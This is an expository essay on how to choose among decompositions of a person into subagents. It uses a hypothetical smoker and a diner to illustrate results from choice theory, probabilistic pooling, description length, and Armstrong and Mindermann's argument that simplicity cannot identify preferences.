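# Criteria for choosing one division of a person into subagents

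## Why one person can be divided into subagents in many ways

A subagent is a part of a person modelled as having its own aims and some influence on what the person does. People use the idea informally when they say things like "half of me wants to go out and half wants to stay in". Economists, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have formalised it by listing a set of subagents, giving each one a ranking of outcomes (or a probability for each outcome), and adding a combination rule, which turns the subagents' aims or beliefs into one choice. The rule can be a weighted sum, a vote, or an arrangement for taking turns. A decomposition of a person is a set of subagents and a combination rule that together reproduce the person's behaviour.

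Many different divisions into subagents can fit almost any pattern of behaviour, and they can imply completely different accounts of what the person wants. So anyone who wants to use one division needs a criterion for preferring it to the others that fit. Candidates include brevity of description, separateness of the brain mechanisms involved, stability under outside intervention, evolutionary function, and the person's own approval. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, holds that facts about behaviour can't settle which division to choose without added assumptions about value. Others think no division is privileged.

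### Why anyone models a person this way

In the simplest economic model, a person has one ranking of all options and chooses the highest one available. Their choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that whatever they pick from a long list, they also pick from any shorter list that still contains it. Someone could break this condition without being confused. The online post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* describes a person whose choices fit no single ranking. They choose a walk with a friend when they could also go to a dinner party or stay home alone, but they choose the party over the walk when staying home isn't an option.

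Two subagents can switch their choice from one option to another when a third option, which they hadn't chosen, is removed. Suppose one part likes quiet and scores home at 10, a walk at 5 and a party at 3, while another part likes company and scores the party at 20, the walk at 11 and home at 0. They choose the option that gives the worse-served part the largest share of its best available score. (This is a simple version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule from bargaining theory, which the post mentions.) With all three options available, they choose the walk, which gives the quiet part 50% of its best score and the other part 55%. The party would give the quiet part only 30%, and home would give the other part nothing. If home is removed, the quiet part's best available score drops to 5, so the party now gives it 60%. The walk still gives the company part only 55%, so they choose the party.

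John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) reaches a similar model from a different starting point. Coherence theorems hold, roughly, that an agent that never wastes resources must act as if it maximised a single utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. Wentworth points to agents that lack a preference between some outcomes, such as one that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain, likes both toppings together best, and won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can lead this agent through a circle of trades and charge it for each one. Yet no utility function describes its refusals, because it turns down even a small bribe to swap, which an agent that was merely indifferent between the two toppings would accept.

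Wentworth argued that a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, with a finite number of members if the possibilities are finite. The committee accepts a trade only if no member loses by it. For example, if one member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, a trade must leave neither worse off. Human choices seem to depend heavily on how a person got to where they are, so he also proposed the committee model as a hypothesis about people.

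In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with a colleague, he partly changes his mind, accepting the objection that the members of such a committee would do better by making contracts with each other. A member who blocks trades from mushroom to anchovy can give up that veto in return for another member's giving up the veto on trades from anchovy to pepperoni. If they randomise so that anchovy turns up as often as before, the net effect is less mushroom and more pepperoni, which both of them like. If members keep making such contracts, the committee becomes a single utility maximiser. This is a serious problem for the claim that well-designed agents stay committees. It seems a smaller problem for dividing people into subagents, because the objection depends on parts that can make and keep agreements, which cravings generally don't do.

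Even in the original pizza example, the refusals don't determine who is on the committee. Wentworth's pepperoni member doesn't care about mushrooms. But the committee would accept and refuse exactly the same trades if its two members were replaced by one who ranks the pizzas plain, mushroom, pepperoni, both (from worst to best) and one who ranks them plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both. These new members each like both toppings and disagree only about which is better.

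### Ana, who smokes and wants to stop

Ana is a hypothetical smoker who has about ten cigarettes a day, mostly after tense phone calls and on the balcony at work, where two colleagues also smoke. She says she wants to stop and has paid for a course to help her quit. On Sunday evenings she throws away whatever is left in the packet, and by Monday noon she has bought another. She never buys a carton, though it would be cheaper, and she never smokes in front of her niece.

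One decomposition treats Ana as a single agent with poor foresight and one set of aims, including pleasure, health and money. On Sunday she underestimates how much she'll want a cigarette on Monday, so she doesn't expect to miss the packet she throws away. She doesn't buy cartons because she always expects to have stopped by next week. When the call ends badly, she gives the damage from smoking too little weight because it is far off, while the relief is close. Her niece's disappointment would be immediate, so she gives it full weight.

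A different decomposition splits her into a planner, who cares about the next thirty years, and a craver, who wants nicotine in the next ten minutes. The craver has control when something triggers it, and the planner has control the rest of the time. On this account, the Sunday ritual is the planner's way of disarming the craver, buying single packets is a form of rationing, and the planner stays in control during the niece's visits.

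The remaining decomposition has three drives, for calm, company and health, and none of them is about cigarettes. Ana does whatever scores highest on a weighted sum of the three, and the weights change during the day. A bad phone call raises the weight on calm, the balcony raises the weight on company, and a cigarette happens to serve both. On Sunday evening she is already calm and has no one to keep up with, so what she does with the packet depends on health. One packet at a time is enough for calm, and more would be worse for health. When she is with her niece, company and health favor the same choice.

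All three divisions fit the description, but they imply very different things about what Ana wants. If she is one agent with poor foresight, she likes smoking and is mistaken about her future. If she is a planner and a craver, the craver wants nicotine and the planner wants her never to use it again. If she is three drives, no part of her wants nicotine for its own sake, and a quieter job with different colleagues might give every part what it wants.

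More observation would rule out particular versions of each account, since a few anecdotes are a tiny sample of Ana's policy, the full map from situations to the actions she would take in them. But it may not settle which account is right. Each account has parts that can be adjusted (how bad the foresight is, what sets off the craver, how the weights move), and formal results on models of this kind suggest that these adjustments can make an account fit a very wide range of behavior.

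### How little the choices rule out

Taking turns is the easiest combination rule to study. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, call it an ownership rule, under which each menu, or set of options on offer, belongs to one self, who picks its favourite. The selves might be rapid and contemplative, or selfish and generous. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler showed in 2002 that with enough selves, this sort of model can account for any choices from a finite set of options. To do this, one can assign each menu its own self, which ranks highest whatever the person chose from it. A model this flexible explains nothing, because it is consistent with every possible choice.

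Even if the modeller has to specify in advance how the selves' preferences combine, the resulting theory typically rules out no choices unless the number of selves is also restricted. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show this in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*. They measure how irrational a set of choices is by its violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and show that the range of choices a combination rule is guaranteed to explain grows linearly with the number of selves. The earlier working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), shows that if the rule doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, five selves per violation are generically enough. Someone with ten violations would therefore need no more than about fifty selves, and nothing in the choices themselves excludes a division into that many.

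The number of selves therefore matters, because a model with few enough selves rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose Ana picks soup when lunch is soup, salad or stew. When the canteen adds bread, she picks salad, and when it also adds fish, she picks stew. Each time, she switches to a dish that was already on the menu. No single self with a fixed ranking could make her choices on any two of these menus, because if its favorite dish on the longer menu is also on the shorter one, it must pick that dish from both. So explaining Ana's choices takes three selves, one for each menu. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi use an example with this structure to show that two selves taking turns can't produce every pattern that other two-stage models of choice can.

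They also consider a stricter model, in which control passes from one self to the other at most once as a menu grows, much as a parent might let a child make small decisions but keep the large ones. They prove that choices fit this model exactly when an inconsistency of the soup-and-salad kind occurs at most once along any chain of growing menus. A person's choices could fail this test. But the test depends on assuming two selves and a particular pattern of control in advance, and the number of selves was not inferred from Ana's lunches.

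A person's choices can fail to reveal how their subagents' votes are combined, even when the model rules out some behaviour. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) models a person who may find several options on a menu acceptable, or none. The person contains voters, and an option is acceptable if more than a certain share of them endorse it. Depending on the threshold, a single vote may be enough or a majority may be needed. Alcantud and colleagues prove that every threshold from zero up to, but not including, one explains exactly the same behaviour. The model requires only that an option acceptable on one menu stays acceptable on any smaller menu that includes it. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether an option needed one vote or a majority. The two rules typically need different numbers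 of voters to explain the same choices, but this helps to choose between them only if there is some reason to prefer fewer voters.

### Splitting a probability distribution

The most general result of this kind uses probabilities instead of rankings. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with more probability on the outcomes the agent tends to bring about. They focus mainly on neural networks, but they use human drives as examples, and the mathematics requires only a finite list of outcomes.

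Their combination rule is logarithmic pooling. Take the probability each subagent gives to an outcome, raise it to the power of that subagent's weight, multiply the results together, and rescale so that the total over all outcomes is one. With two subagents of equal weight this comes to

P(o) = √(P₁(o) × P₂(o)) / Z,

where Z does the rescaling. A subagent that gives an outcome almost no probability can drag the whole agent away from it, so each part has something close to a veto.

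Lee and colleagues state in Theorem 11 that any agent which assigns every outcome a nonzero probability can be factored under this rule into any number of subagents, all different from each other and from the whole. The weights can be chosen freely, as long as at least two are above zero. Even if some of the subagents are fixed in advance, there are others that make the full set pool back to the original agent (Theorem 12).

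Suppose that in her afternoon break Ana smokes with probability 0.5, goes for a walk with probability 0.3 and stays at her desk with probability 0.2. We can divide her into two subagents by choosing a positive number t for each outcome. One subagent gets Ana's probabilities multiplied by the t's, the other gets them divided by the t's, and both sets are rescaled to sum to 1. When the two are pooled with equal weights, the t's cancel, which gives back Ana's original probabilities. The table shows the results for two choices of the t's.

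| | Smokes | Walks | Stays at desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| t = (2, 1, 1), multiplied | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| t = (2, 1, 1), divided | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| t = (1, 1, 2), multiplied | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| t = (1, 1, 2), divided | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

With t = (2, 1, 1), Ana looks like a part that is keen on smoking pooled with a part that would cut it down. With t = (1, 1, 2), she looks like a conscientious part that wants to stay at her desk pooled with a part that will do nearly anything to get away from it, and their conflict has little to do with smoking. Both pairs pool back to exactly (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Since t can be any three positive numbers, there are infinitely many other such pairs.

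Fixing one part in advance does little to narrow down the division either. We could require that Ana contain a workaholic who would stay at the desk 80% of the time and smoke or walk 10% of the time each. These probabilities look nothing like Ana's, but pooling this part at equal weight with one that has probabilities (0.725, 0.261, 0.014) gives Ana again. Both theorems define one part as whatever remains after dividing out the others, so that part absorbs any mistake made in choosing them. Being sure of one subagent, such as a craver, therefore doesn't settle the rest of the decomposition.

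### Asking that every part should gain

Lee and colleagues do have a condition that separates some decompositions from others. They measure how well a subagent does by the logarithm of the probability it gives to what happens, so it does well when the things it expects and favours come about. Its gain from membership is

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o),

the average score it gets when the whole agent is in charge, minus the average it would get by acting alone. A decomposition is strictly unanimous if every part has a positive gain. The thought is that a coalition in which everyone does better has some reason to hold together.

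Requiring every subagent to gain rules out many divisions. If there are only two outcomes, such as smoking and not smoking, two different subagents can never both gain. If the probabilities are combined by a plain weighted average instead of logarithmic pooling, strict unanimity is impossible for any number of outcomes. Near-copies of the whole agent, tilted slightly in different directions, generally can't all gain either, which rules out the easiest way of multiplying subagents. Both pairs in the table also fail. With t = (2, 1, 1), the two parts have gains of −0.228 and −0.003 (using natural logarithms), so both would be better off alone. With t = (1, 1, 2), the desk-loving part gains 0.004 and its partner loses 0.126.

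Lee and colleagues construct a family of decompositions that pass. In a small example from this family, two parts have probabilities (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.1). Both parts strongly favour the same outcome, but each has a different second choice, which the other strongly dislikes. Pooling them with equal weights gives about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011). The shared outcome becomes nearly certain, the second choices become very unlikely, and both parts gain 0.129.

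More than one decomposition can pass the test. In that pair, we can multiply the first part's probability for the second outcome by 1.1, divide the second part's by 1.1, and rescale. The two changes cancel in the pool, so the whole agent is unchanged. The gains are now 0.139 and 0.127, both still positive.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. Lee and colleagues prove in a continuity lemma that, with the pool held fixed, a part's gain changes smoothly as the part changes, so a part that strictly gains still gains after any small enough adjustment. Since opposite tilts cancel, every strictly unanimous decomposition has infinitely many others like it for the same agent. Lee and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves, but it is a short inference from their lemma. It means that strict unanimity rules out some decompositions but doesn't single one out.

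There are other reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Lee and colleagues show that a part which gains can be split into smaller parts, one of which loses, even though the whole agent hasn't changed, so the verdict depends on how finely the agent is divided. They also say that the parts need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona inside a trained model. The same caution surely applies to people. Ana's probabilities factor in a certain way, but the same probabilities would factor that way whatever was going on in her head.

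### What a criterion is supposed to do

If behaviour doesn't settle which decomposition to choose, the choice should depend on its purpose. Suppose a friend of Ana's wants to predict whether she'll smoke at a wedding next month. Any two decompositions that reproduce Ana's whole policy will make the same prediction, so either will do. In practice, though, the friend has seen only a small part of the policy, and decompositions that agree on that part can disagree about the wedding. A criterion for choosing a decomposition to predict behaviour should therefore favour those that generalise well to unseen cases.

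Suppose that Ana asks the friend to hide her cigarettes during the wedding, then asks for them back halfway through the evening. The friend may have predicted everything correctly and still need to know which part's aims count, and how much. If the craver is a part of Ana with wants of its own, perhaps the friend should take those wants into account. If the second request comes from bad foresight, perhaps the friend should stick to the first.

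Economists draw a similar line between positive models, which are meant to describe how people choose, and welfare analysis, which asks what would be good for them. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a method of welfare analysis that covers a wide variety of non-standard models of behaviour, working from the coherent aspects of choice that those models are meant to capture. If the method works, one can say something about a person's welfare without first deciding which model of them is right. A criterion's success at one of these jobs doesn't show that it can do the other. For example, a decomposition might predict Ana's behaviour perfectly without helping her friend decide whether to hand back the packet.

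## The shortest description of behaviour

If Ana's friend only wants to predict her, the obvious choice is the division that gives the shortest complete account of what she does. The minimum description length principle formalises this idea. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data with its help. A subagent is worth including if it makes this total shorter.

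### Patterns that save bits

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used compression to say when a pattern is real rather than imagined. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. A program printed it by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones and adding random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits, but with enough errors it takes just as many or more. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

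Daniel Dennett argues in "Real Patterns" that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. He thinks beliefs and desires pass this test easily. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if you throw a brick at them, because people generally don't want bricks to hit them. Predicting the same thing by tracing the light into the eye and the signals through the nerves would be hopeless. On this view, people's wants are real even if the brain contains no separate object for each one.

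A two-part code makes the saving precise. Its length is

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model, and L(D | M) is the number it takes to write down the data for someone who already has the model. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event to which the model gives probability p, so likely events are cheap and surprises are expensive.

If Ana smokes in 260 of 1,000 waking half-hours, a model that uses only this overall rate needs about 827 bits to list which ones they are. An observer might also have a record of her calls and breaks, which shows 200 half-hours when she has just had a tense call or is out on the balcony. If she smokes in 180 of those and in 80 of the other 800, a model in which a craver takes over on these 200 occasions and a planner is in charge the rest of the time needs about 469 bits for the same list. Adding the craver saves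 358 bits, so it belongs in the description if it takes fewer than 358 extra bits to say what it wants and when it takes over.

The same sum rules out giving Ana a separate self for every menu. L(D | M) is then zero, but L(M) is at least the length of a plain list of her choices, so the model doesn't shorten the description.

Dennett thinks compression can leave more than one good account of a person. He imagines two interpreters, Jones and Brown, whose accounts of Ella's beliefs and desires are both compact and reliable in the long run. They disagree about particular cases, perhaps even about whether she will take her own life, and each treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. A two-part code is stricter because it counts the exceptions towards the total length, and one total will usually be smaller. But the totals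 could be nearly equal even when the accounts disagree about something very important.

Crediting the craver with those 358 bits is also a problem, because a reflex with no aims that makes Ana smoke after tense calls would save just as many.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) worked out a way to tell when describing a system by its aims makes the description shorter. They call a system a device when we describe it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is simplest to describe as an agent, even when it doesn't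 search ahead, because describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

The observer begins with even odds that a system is an agent or a device. Each side is a weighted mixture of many specific descriptions, and in the most general version a description that takes ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the mixture of agents and the mixture of devices give to what the system did. Since a higher probability means a shorter code, this is much the same comparison as the two-part code makes. It also has a guarantee behind it. However long the observer watches, predicting with such a mixture costs at most ℓ bits more in total than predicting with the best description in it, where ℓ is the length of that description. This is probably the strongest reason to favour short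 descriptions when the aim is prediction.

Orseau and colleagues tried a simplified version on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a table that gives its next move for each combination of its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables, and one of them makes it follow walls. Described as an agent, the triangle usually takes the best step towards its goal, which is one of the balloons. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves, and the method classified some of its paths as an agent's and others as a device's.

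The model also allows the goal to change partway through. In effect, this treats the triangle as several subagents taking turns, with each handover lengthening the description. At step t the model gives a switch a probability of 1/(t + 1), so a switch at step 100 adds about 6.7 bits, plus the bits needed to name the new goal. A triangle that switches goals occasionally still counts as an agent, but if it switched every few steps, the switches would soon add more bits than the goals saved.

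This is a good model of how to test a proposed set of subagents. But the four goals and the method of finding a route were specified in advance, and the result can depend on whether computing time counts. If it doesn't, one can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a single general-purpose interpreter, so the lengths of the two descriptions never differ by more than a fixed amount. If it does, Orseau and colleagues found that nearly everything may look like an agent, because they count every step a device takes but not the time an agent spends planning. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal. That may be sensible, but the behaviour doesn't determine how large the correction should be.

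### Counting selves

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, used a cruder measure of length, the number of selves. They looked for the smallest set of rankings, one for each self, such that every option the person chooses from a menu is the best on that menu according to at least one ranking.

With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the person's choices. At least one option, b, is not chosen from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a self that ranks it first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b, the self that ranks it first explains the choice. If the person chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one option, because b isn't chosen from the full menu, and a self that ranks a missing option first will pick b.

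Nearly all possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 selves. Kalai and colleagues proved that the share needing fewer goes to zero as N grows, and their formula puts it below 0.2% for 20 options. Similarly, most random pictures have no description shorter than the dot-by-dot list. If two selves are enough to explain someone's choices among 20 dishes, those choices have a regularity that random ones would almost never have.

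For particular ways of choosing, the count sometimes matches common sense and sometimes doesn't.

| Way of choosing | Fewest rankings that explain it |
|---|---|
| Chicken over steak, but steak if frogs' legs are also on the menu | 2 |
| The most moral option, unless it is too costly to oneself | typically 2 |
| The best job candidate from whichever field has the most applicants | one per field |
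| The second-largest slice of cake | log₂ N, rounded up |
| The middle candidate on a left–right scale | more than N − 6√N, at most N − √N + 1 |

Someone who always takes the second-largest slice probably wants cake and doesn't want to look greedy. With sixteen slices, the minimum is four selves, none of which corresponds to either of those wants. For the voter who picks the middle candidate, the minimum with 100 candidates is more than 40 selves, although the obvious explanation is that the voter feels two opposite pulls and balances them. In a version of their paper from the year before, Kalai and colleagues concluded that many rankings aren't a meaningful explanation of this voter. Their method allows only one combination rule, in which a single self decides each menu, so it needs many selves to describe a person who compromises.

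Counting selves also leaves out the length of the rule for when each self decides. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that part of the appeal of the frogs' legs explanation is how easy it is to state when each ranking applies. This rule can be much longer than the description of the selves. Writing down one ranking of ten dishes takes about 22 bits, and "the other self decides if there are frogs' legs" takes only a few more. But ten dishes make 1,013 menus with at least two dishes, so an arbitrary list of which of two selves decides each menu could take up to 1,013 bits.

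People also make mistakes, and a model that attributes each one to another self will have too many selves. Liang (2019), in *Inference of preference heterogeneity from choice data*, dealt with this by minimising the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices together, which is close to a two-part code. If the choices come from somewhat careless maximisation of a few preferences, this method can recover the number of preferences.

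Finding the minimum may be difficult. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, proved that the problem is NP-complete when an observer has seen choices from only some menus. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and such a method would also solve a large family of other hard problems quickly. The problem is easier, relative to the amount of data, when the observer knows what the person would choose from every possible menu, but with 20 options there are over a million menus. This difficulty doesn't count against brevity as a standard of what makes one division better than another, but it means that an observer who has found a three-self explanation often can't be sure that there isn't a two-self one.

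### The diner and the frogs' legs

Knowing the minimum number of selves may not be enough to identify them. Suppose a diner picks chicken over steak, chicken over frogs' legs and steak over frogs' legs, but picks steak when all three are on the menu. One ranking can't explain this, because adding frogs' legs switches the choice from chicken to steak. Two rankings can, but five different pairs would work.

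| One self ranks | The other self ranks | Frogs' legs are |
|---|---|---|
| chicken, steak, frogs' legs | steak, chicken, frogs' legs | worst for both |
| chicken, frogs' legs, steak | steak, frogs' legs, chicken | second for both |
| chicken, frogs' legs, steak | steak, chicken, frogs' legs | second for one, worst for the other |
| chicken, steak, frogs' legs | steak, frogs' legs, chicken | worst for one, second for the other |
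| frogs' legs, chicken, steak | steak, chicken, frogs' legs | best for one, worst for the other |

Anyone cooking for this diner would want to know which pair is right. If both selves like frogs' legs least, the cook should never serve them. If both rank them second, frogs' legs are a compromise that spares each self its least favourite dish.

Counting the length of the combination rule as well helps a little. The shortest rule is probably that the steak-loving self decides whenever frogs' legs are on the menu. This works only if that self ranks chicken above frogs' legs, which rules out the pair of selves for which frogs' legs are a compromise. (That pair needs a slightly longer rule, such as giving the steak-loving self control when steak and frogs' legs are both available.) But under the shortest rule the other self chooses only between chicken and steak, so frogs' legs can go anywhere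 in its ranking. The remaining descriptions therefore include one in which this self likes frogs' legs best but decides only when they are unavailable.

Kalai and colleagues also take from the economist Amartya Sen a way to explain the diner's choices without a second self. The diner trusts only a good kitchen with steak, and a kitchen that offers frogs' legs is probably good.

The diner's case is typical of this model. Kopylov (2019), in *Minimal Rationalizations*, reports that the smallest set of rankings is never unique, except when one ranking is enough or in a very special case with two exactly opposite rankings. Opposition alone doesn't guarantee uniqueness, since the rankings in the compromise pair are exactly opposite and four other pairs also fit. Kopylov objects that the rankings have no clear empirical meaning if the model doesn't specify when each one determines the choice.

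His own model is stricter. The observer sees every option that a person is willing to choose from each menu, and these options must be exactly the selves' favourites. Only one pair of rankings can then explain each of at least 95% of the patterns that two rankings can explain, and the share approaches 100% as the number of options grows. With three or more rankings, the full set of rankings is rarely unique.

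In the diner's case, this would mean watching many dinners. If frogs' legs are worst for both selves, the diner will never order them when there is chicken. If they are second for both, the diner will sometimes order them instead of chicken, on nights when the steak-loving self decides. So uniqueness is possible, but only if we assume that every self gets a turn at every menu. That assumption may be reasonable for moods, but it looks wrong for Ana, whose craver seems to get no turn in front of her niece.

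### Planner and reward

The diner's selves at least choose what they like best. Once a model allows people to make systematic mistakes, it can describe what they want in many more ways, and preferring short descriptions does much less to narrow the options. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case of a person with one set of aims.

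A person's policy can be split into a reward, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and foolishness. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, that is, if a person who wanted R and planned in way p would do exactly what this person does.

Ana's behaviour is compatible with any reward, and so with her wanting anything, because a planner can output π whatever reward it is given. This is easy to prove. One would expect a preference for simple explanations to rule out such planners, as it does similar cases elsewhere in science.

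Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. They then described three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy perfectly and say nothing sensible about what anyone wants:

- The reward is zero everywhere and the planner just outputs π. Ana wants nothing and goes through the motions.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Ana wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
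- The reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward. Ana hates everything she does, and she always does what she hates most.

The three degenerate pairs are each about as short as a description of π. This is close to the minimum, because applying any compatible pair's planner to its reward produces π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than π.

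How much longer a degenerate pair can be than the shortest compatible pair depends on the programming language. One could rig a language so that a favoured pair had a one-character name and every other pair had a very long one. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann use four conversions. Three of them turn any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth reverses the signs of the planner and the reward. A language is c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits to the length of a pair. In ordinary programming languages, each conversion seems to take only a short piece of code. In a c-reasonable language, converting the shortest compatible pair into any of the degenerate pairs adds at most c bits, so every degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum.

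The sign reversal has a more troubling result. For any planner p, the planner −p does with each reward what p would do with its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. If Ana wants to be healthy and is fairly good at it, there is an equally accurate description in which she wants to be ill and is bad at it in exactly the corresponding way. The lengths of the two descriptions differ by at most c bits.

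### What the theorem leaves open

These results are proved, but they don't show that the shortest description is degenerate. That would be true only if the sensible description, the one that matches human judgements about what a person wants and where they go wrong, were noticeably longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and give informal arguments. A sensible description has to fix the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so a description that matches one set of judgements seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. And people have looked for a simple recipe for a very long time without finding one.

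None of these arguments is conclusive. A sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate Ana's behaviour, because her behaviour is complicated too. If her brain works by applying a planner to a reward, the shortest program for her policy might contain that planner and that reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since each would contain the sensible pair plus some wrapping. In a weighting by 2^−ℓ, even 20 bits of wrapping would make a degenerate pair about a million times less likely. In a report published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2018), a referee of an earlier draft made the related objection that the constant could be large and that the complexity assumption lacked justification. The referee still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after the author response.

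The conjecture still seems more likely than not. A short program for a person's behaviour would probably look like a simulation of a brain that grew up in certain surroundings, and there is no particular reason for one part of it to be labelled as what the person wants. The sign reversal is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If reversing both signs takes three extra bits, brevity favours the original by only eight to one, which is too small a margin for deciding whether to help someone get well or fall ill.

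The same trick works in physics, where one could say that the universe started empty and that the only law of nature is a list of everything that happens, so one might object that this argument proves too much. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* has a similar example, in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. He answers that when two physical theories always make the same predictions, either will do for any practical purpose. But two accounts of what a person wants can make identical predictions and still call for opposite actions from anyone trying to help. A commenter on the post gives the example of a helper who decides that people who drink coffee don't really want it and drink it out of weakness, or, by the same kind of reasoning, that people who avoid heroin really want it and avoid it by mistake.

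### Reversing one subagent at a time

Armstrong and Mindermann consider only one planner and one reward, but the sign reversal seems to extend to any number of subagents. This assumes that each subagent has its own reward and planner, and that the combination rule works on the planners' recommendations, as it does when subagents vote or take turns. Reversing the signs of both a subagent's reward and its planner doesn't change its recommendations, so the person's behaviour stays the same.

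A person with k subagents has 2^k versions, because each subagent can be reversed or left as it is. Specifying which ones to reverse takes k bits and one short routine. Ana has two subagents, a planner and a craver, so there are four versions of her. In one, the craver hates nicotine but takes it by mistake every time it gets control. In another, the planner wants her to die young and tries to achieve this by throwing away her cigarettes and paying for a course to help her quit.

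When the combination rule adds up weighted scores, as in the account of Ana with three drives, reversing a drive's scores leaves her behaviour unchanged only if the drive's weight also becomes negative. A modeller could rule out this reversal by requiring every weight to be positive. This assumes that people tend to do what their parts want, which is surely right for most parts of most people. But it is an added assumption, and it saves at most a few bits.

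Brevity can therefore give good reason to think that Ana's behaviour has two sources, one active after tense calls and the other on Sunday evenings. It gives only very weak reason to think that the first favours smoking and the second opposes it.

### Attempts to rescue brevity

A degenerate pair might be short but slow, so counting running time as well as length could remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann considered two such measures, one that adds the running time to the length and one that adds its logarithm. Neither helps against the pair with zero reward, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The pair that rewards following the policy is slower if its planner has to run the policy once for every available action to compare them. But if the planner has access to the reward's source code, it can check whether the code is just a wrapper around a policy and, if so, run that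 policy once. The reversed version of this pair can use the same shortcut.

Limiting only the length of the reward, or only the length of the planner, doesn't work either. The pair with zero reward has the simplest possible reward, and the other two degenerate pairs have extremely simple planners. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but one can get around this rule by dividing up the situations. For example, on weekdays Ana wants nothing and follows her list, and at weekends she wants to do whatever is on the list. This splits the complexity between the planner and the reward in whatever proportion the rule requires. Reversing the signs of a balanced pair also leaves it about as balanced as before.

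Restricting the planners is far more effective. If everyone is rational, or rational apart from random slips, Ana can't be a person who wants to be ill and always fails. But the restriction has to be tight. Orseau and colleagues gave equal weight to every error rate from 0 to 1, so a triangle that never takes the best step towards the red balloon can count as an agent that wants to reach it and nearly always gets it wrong. Under their formula, this explains the triangle's path much better than random movement does.

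Even a completely fixed planner doesn't determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that when a planner usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, its behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential, which is a number attached to each situation. Adding a bonus for arriving in a situation and taking it back on leaving, with an adjustment for delay, doesn't change how the person behaves. An observer couldn't tell whether Ana enjoys arriving on the balcony and dislikes leaving it by the same amount, or doesn't care about either. This problem is much milder than the sign reversal, because the potential never changes which policy is best.

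Fixing the planner risks choosing the wrong one. If the model allows only for random slips, it will count any systematic bias as part of what the person wants. Ana's poor foresight would then count as indifference to her health in thirty years' time.

More recent work on inferring rewards hasn't removed the need for an assumption of this sort. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) deals with several players who respond to each other, which is closer to a set of subagents than a single planner is, but its method still requires some of the players to be approximately optimal. It also aims only for a reward that would lead to approximately the same best responses, rather than the true reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and instead learns how people turn rewards into behaviour from examples in which the reward is already known. This could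 work well where an experimenter can set the reward, for instance by paying people to reach a certain square on a board. Examples involving cigarettes seem harder to get, because someone would have to know what a group of smokers really wanted before the method could be applied to Ana.

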